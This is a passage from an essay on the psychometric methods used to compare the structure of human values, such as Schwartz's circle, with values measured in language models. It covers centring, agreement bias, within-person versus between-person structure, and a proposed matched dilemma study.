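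The main argument against centring is that a person's average rating may be meaningful. Someone who rates all ten values highly may be guided more by values in general. In the European sample, people with higher average ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). The raw score for self-direction had a correlation of 0.23 with a sense of direction, but the centred score had a correlation of only 0.11.

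These correlations don't settle the matter, because someone who tends to agree with any statement would agree with those about values and those about well-being. The link with self-rated health is harder to explain this way, since the answers to that question run from very bad to very good, but it is also weaker, at 0.14. Borg and Bardi recommend considering raw ratings and leave open whether researchers should centre. They also note that among people with little formal education, ratings of the Big Five personality traits showed the expected five factors only after researchers made a similar correction for each person's average.

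### Separating agreement from values

Instead of subtracting the average, researchers can estimate it alongside the values. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, did this with 98 national samples from the European Social Survey, covering 33 countries. Their model adds one term to the simple model of the circle. A person's answer to question i is

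xᵢ = m + a cos θᵢ + b sin θᵢ + a remainder specific to the question

where m is agreement bias, the tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the question. It has the same weight in all 21 questions. The angles θᵢ come from the pooled answers of all the countries. The terms a and b describe a person's position on two diagonal axes of the circle, one running from personal to social values and the other from growth to self-protection.

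| Source of variation | Lowest sample | Highest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | 12% | 32% |
| Personal or social focus | 10% | 29% |
| Growth or protection | 2% | 22% |

In some samples, agreement bias accounted for more variation than either axis of values. In Turkey in 2008 it accounted for 32%, compared with 10% for the axis of personal or social focus and 2% for the axis of growth or protection. The growth or protection axis fell below 5% in nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. Each of the 21 questions contributes 4.8% of the variation, so the axis explained about as much as a single question, or less. Strack and Dobewall conclude that the value structure in these samples is nearly one-dimensional. The axis was stronger in more developed countries, with a correlation of 0.76 across countries surveyed in the same round.

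Removing a common component therefore doesn't always reveal a full circle. In the worked example, removing g revealed two equal dimensions, but in these nine samples one axis of values remained much weaker than the other even after the model separated out agreement bias. The fixed angles may exaggerate that weakness. If people in a country understood some questions differently, their answers would fit the pooled angles poorly, and the axis would look weaker than it is. The three terms also leave more than half of the variation in the Turkish sample unexplained, and some of that could come from dimensions the model doesn't include.

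### What unrelated directions would look like

A low count after centring means little without a comparison. Take ten directions of equal length that are all perpendicular to one another, so that the values have nothing in common and no particular order. Subtracting their average leaves nine equally important dimensions. Any two of them account for

2 / 9 = 22%

of the variation. Twenty such directions would give 2/19, or about 11%. The 22% is the baseline for the 72.5% that Han and colleagues found among ten values.

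The baseline holds only if the directions have equal lengths. If two of the ten are twice as long as the rest, two components account for 51% of the variance after centring, even though all ten are perpendicular. A direction may be longer only because its contrast set was more extreme, so researchers should rescale the directions to equal length before counting dimensions.

Centring also creates some opposition between values. Ten perpendicular directions have cosine similarities of 0 before centring and −1/9 after it. Centring people's ratings has the same effect, and ranking has a similar one. Mildly negative similarities between centred value directions are therefore not evidence that a model treats those values as conflicting.

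The statistical test for the circle also has a problem. Abootorabi and colleagues report that the probability of getting their best match by chance is below one in ten trillion. Their calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as separate observations, but the pairs come from only 20 directions, so one badly estimated direction would affect 19 pairs. A fairer test would shuffle the names of the 20 values many times and record how often a random order matched the circle as well as the real one. A correlation of 0.51 would probably pass, but the weaker matches in small or instruction-tuned models might not.

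## Is one model comparable to a population of people?

Even with perfect measuring tools, the usual comparison would be between one model and many people. Arditi and colleagues recorded how one model's activations changed from request to request, while Schwartz and Cieciuch looked at how answers to the same questions differed from person to person. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, describe these options using Cattell's data box, whose three axes are people, questions and occasions. Researchers can follow one person over many occasions or compare many people on a single occasion, and the two sets of data needn't have the same structure.

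### What everyone shares

Suppose a hundred people are deciding which paid jobs to accept, and some of the jobs would hurt someone. Each person's willingness to take a job is

willingness = w × pay − 2 × harm

Pay and harm vary independently from job to job, each with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone gives harm a weight of 2, but the weight on pay, w, ranges from 0.5 to 1.5.

Harm accounts for 94% of the variation in the decisions of the person who cares least about pay, and 64% for the person who cares most. But if we subtract one person's answer about a job from another's, the harm term cancels and leaves (w₁ − w₂) × pay. A factor analysis of the hundred people would therefore find one dimension, interest in money, and would not detect harm. A researcher who compared harmful and harmless jobs within any one person's answers would find a harm direction. Both methods could find one dimension,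 but it would be a different dimension in each case.

Values are likely to relate to each other differently between people than within one person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* points out that two things that draw on the same limited resource can rise together between people but trade off within each person. Rich people may both travel more and give more to charity than poor people, although any one person has less to give after paying for a holiday.

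The number of dimensions can also differ between one person and a population. Borsboom (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, recounts simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, who gave each simulated person a different structure with up to four factors. One factor was still enough to describe the differences between these people. This can happen because an analysis of one person uses departures from that person's own average, while an analysis of many people also depends on how their averages differ. In other simulations, every person had a single factor, but researchers could make the differences between people as complicated as they liked.

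According to Borsboom, the number of dimensions found in a population carries over to individuals only if the same measurement structure holds for every person and people's average answers differ only because the underlying factors differ. A complete match between each individual and the population would require much more. For example, if 20% of people had an IQ above 115, every person would have to score above 115 20% of the time.

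Borsboom concludes that a structure found between people is no evidence about the structure within each of them. This is logically right, but the two structures do sometimes match. *Can the Big Five Explain Both Interindividual Differences and Intraindividual Changes* followed 12,901 people in a Dutch household panel over 11 years and found the five personality factors both between people and within them. The structures did not match in a study described in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, where fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but a few individuals seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it. Researchers therefore have to test whether the two structures match for values.

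### The circle within individuals

Schwartz explains the circle by conflicts within a person, but most of the evidence for it comes from correlations across people. In a 2017 study, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz tested whether the circle also exists within individuals. They used five samples: 2,261 British residents, 327 British psychology students, 69 other students in Britain, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran.

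Their method was unfolding. The program turns each person's ratings into dissimilarities, then places people and values on a shared map so as to minimise

misfit = Σ (δ_pv − b × d_pv)²

where δ_pv is the dissimilarity between person p and value v, d_pv is the distance between them on the map, and b adjusts the overall scale.

Suppose the values lie on a circle of radius 1 and one person sits halfway from the centre to benevolence. That person is 0.5 from benevolence, 1.12 from values a quarter of the way round, and 1.5 from the value directly opposite, so their ratings should fall steadily with distance around the circle. No position would fit someone who gave top ratings to both benevolence and power and low ratings to everything else. A correlation across people can't detect this misfit because it doesn't represent individuals.

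After centring each person's ratings, the researchers found that the values formed a circle in all five samples, largely in the predicted order. The map represented most individuals well. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* later found the expected circle by unfolding survey answers from 1,149 people in Britain and 1,523 in Switzerland.

The circular shape alone is weak evidence. Borg and Bardi warn that adding a large constant to every dissimilarity makes each person look about equally far from every value. The program then puts the people in a clump with the values in a ring around them, and the fit is nearly perfect whatever people answered. Centred ratings have no obvious zero point, so the right constant is hard to choose. But a constant can't put the values in the right order around the ring. Raw ratings avoid the problem because the top of the rating scale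 supplies a natural zero. In the sample of 69 students, coordinates in the main plane of the map from raw ratings had a correlation of 0.964 with those from centred ratings.

*Value incoherence precedes value change* provides another check by using unfolding to compare real and shuffled ratings from 13 samples of children and adolescents. A map based on each sample's own answers fitted better than maps of shuffled ratings in all 13 samples, and a map based on Schwartz's theory clearly fitted better in 12.

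Unfolding is the closest established human counterpart to studying the geometry of values in a single model. Abootorabi and colleagues compared 20 value directions inside Qwen to see how values relate within one system, and unfolding measures how well one person's priorities fit together. The match isn't exact. One person's ten ratings are too few to fix the positions of ten values on a plane, so unfolding uses data from everyone in the sample and assumes that they all share one arrangement. A single model doesn't require this pooling, since researchers can record its activations on thousands of inputs.

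Studies that follow people through their daily lives come closer in this respect. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, asked 374 people which values mattered in what they were doing at the time, and collected reports on 13,873 acts. The circle appeared only for acts people had chosen to do. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, separated between-person from within-person structure, using both questionnaires and week-long records of everyday actions. All four resulting structures agreed with Schwartz's theory to some degree. For human values, then, the between-person circle seems to be a fair guide to the within-person one, but these studies don't show whether the same holds for language models.

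### What could serve as a population of models

Researchers have several ways of turning models into a population, and each corresponds to something different in people.

| "Respondents" | Nearest human counterpart | What their differences reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Different people | Training data, methods and design |
| One model with many personas | An actor in many roles | Knowledge of different kinds of people |
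| Repeated samples from one model | One person asked the same thing again | Randomness in the answers |
| Checkpoints from one training run | One person at different ages | The course of training |
| One model in many prompt contexts | One person in many situations | Sensitivity to circumstances |

Different models are the best match for different people, but there are few independent ones. Developers train on overlapping text, copy one another's methods and release several versions of the same model. Suppose 50 models come from ten families of five, and models in the same family correlate at 0.5. A standard correction for clustered samples gives

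50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 17

so for estimating an average, the 50 models are worth about 17 independent ones. The largest component across 50 models may therefore rest on fewer cases than it appears to.

Researchers can create many personas, but they decide how those personas differ. Variation across repeated samples leaves out whatever a model always does, as in the Q-sort study.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Checkpoints would be useful for studying how values develop, but treating them as a population would be misleading. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly across checkpoints, just as shoe size and vocabulary do in a growing child. A factor analysis would probably find one large dimension that mostly reflects training time.

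### 106 models and 95,000 people

*Do LLMs Have Values?*, by Keqing Zhang and colleagues, is the largest comparison of this kind. It compares 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models answered 242 of the survey's questions in 625 contexts. Each context described a situation that combined four kinds of pressure (economic, normative, hierarchical and from risks to the community), each at one of five levels. The researchers converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values, which gave each person one set of ten scores and each model 625 sets.

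On a two-dimensional map of these scores, the models cluster at the edge of the human range. The map can distort distances, but most models are also far from people when all ten scores are used. The researchers used a distance that combines differences in average scores with differences in spread. The largest distance between any two national groups was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. Differences in average scores made up about 92% of the squared distance between models and people. A factor analysis of models would therefore miss most of what sets these models apart from people, to the extent that the models share those differences.

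The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 closed models in their main table were closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Most of the open models were closest to other types.

Zhang and colleagues describe the models' values as a narrow core, but their figures suggest that models also differ a good deal from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the human average, and a small Hunyuan model was 0.410 from it. The two models must therefore be at least 1.095 apart, about twice the average distance between two people (0.527). The six GPT models in the table were much more alike. They were all 0.95 to 1.14 from the human average, and stimulation ranked first in each.

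Of 21 representative models, 11 had less total variance in their ten scores than the people in any national group. The researchers take this as evidence that models are more uniform than people. But a model's variance comes from one model answering in 625 situations, while a country's comes from many people who each answered once. Nobody has given one person the survey in 625 imagined situations, and such a person's answers might also vary less than a whole country's. The other ten models varied across situations at least as much as the people in the most uniform national group, which is a lot for a single respondent.

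Two features of the scoring also affect the comparison. A model's score averages its possible answers, weighted by probability, which removes randomness that a person's single answer still contains. The researchers also had five language models decide which values each question measures. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which belong to opposing groups on Schwartz's circle. Anyone who values friends then scores higher on both, so the scoring can weaken the opposition between values. This assignment may also help explain why so many chat assistants appear to value stimulation most.

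Training seems to reduce the spread. Scores from later generations formed tighter clusters on the map in the three model families the researchers traced, and instruction tuning tightened the clusters in the three pairs of models shown in the main comparison. The remaining spread is uneven, as context shifted scores for power, stimulation and hedonism the most and hardly shifted those for universalism or benevolence. Reasoning step by step also made the models' scores about 12% less sensitive to context overall.

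### Why narrow variation hides factors

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ by more than the noise in their answers. Suppose that two values have a true correlation of 0.6, that each varies among people with a variance of 1, and that noise adds 0.5. The reliability of each score is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the observed correlation is

0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40

Now suppose models differ in the same pattern but with a tenth of the variance. Reliability falls to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and the observed correlation to 0.10. A researcher needs about 47 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40 at the usual 5% level, but about 780 for a correlation of 0.10, and there aren't that many independent language models. Parallel analysis would discard the factor, even though the values are related exactly as they are in people.

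Rating scales make this worse. If nearly every model answers 6 out of 6 on benevolence, its correlations with other values depend on a few exceptions. If every model does, those correlations can't be calculated. A low factor count among models could therefore mean that their values have few dimensions, or that developers have trained them towards much the same position on many dimensions.

### A matched comparison

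A fair test would give people and models the same questions, force the same trade-offs, and apply the same analysis at both levels. The ten basic values make 45 pairs. For each pair, researchers could write four dilemmas, one each about work, family, money and politics. Either choice in a dilemma should be reasonable but serve one value at the expense of the other. People could make the resulting 180 choices in four sittings. Researchers should randomize the order of the two options for each question, so that a habit of picking the first one isn't mistaken for a value.

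In each setting, every value is compared with the nine others and scores one point for each comparison it wins. Forced choices stop anyone from rating everything highly. They also make the ten scores add up to 45, which removes one dimension and lowers correlations, but this affects people and models equally. Counting circular preferences, such as preferring security to freedom, freedom to achievement, and achievement to security, provides a check on the quality of the answers. Ten values form 120 sets of three, and random answers would make about 30 of them circular.

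Each score then splits into three parts:

score = average for that setting + the respondent's usual departure from it + the departure specific to that setting

The second part gives the structure between respondents and the third gives the structure within them, so there are four counts of dimensions, two for people and two for models. With only four settings, researchers would have to pool the third part across respondents and assume that everyone has the same structure. To test that assumption, a smaller group of people could answer in dozens of settings over several weeks, as in the studies of everyday acts, and each model could answer in thousands of settings.

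The human sample should also match the model sample in size and diversity. If only 40 reasonably independent models are available, researchers should draw many random groups of 40 people and see how many dimensions they recover from each, then repeat this with groups of 40 people chosen to be as alike as the models are. If Schwartz's circle disappears in those groups, its absence among models is only weak evidence that models' values are structured differently from people's.

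Finally, the researchers could extract activation directions from the same dilemmas and ablate them to see how many a model's choices depend on. That number should be compared with the number of dimensions along which one person's choices vary, not with the ten or nineteen values that describe a population. If a person's choices also varied along only two or three dimensions from one setting to the next, most of the apparent gap would come from comparing variation within a model with variation across people. If models had clearly fewer dimensions than individual people, with the same dilemmas and a similar amount of variation, that would be good evidence that models' values are simpler.
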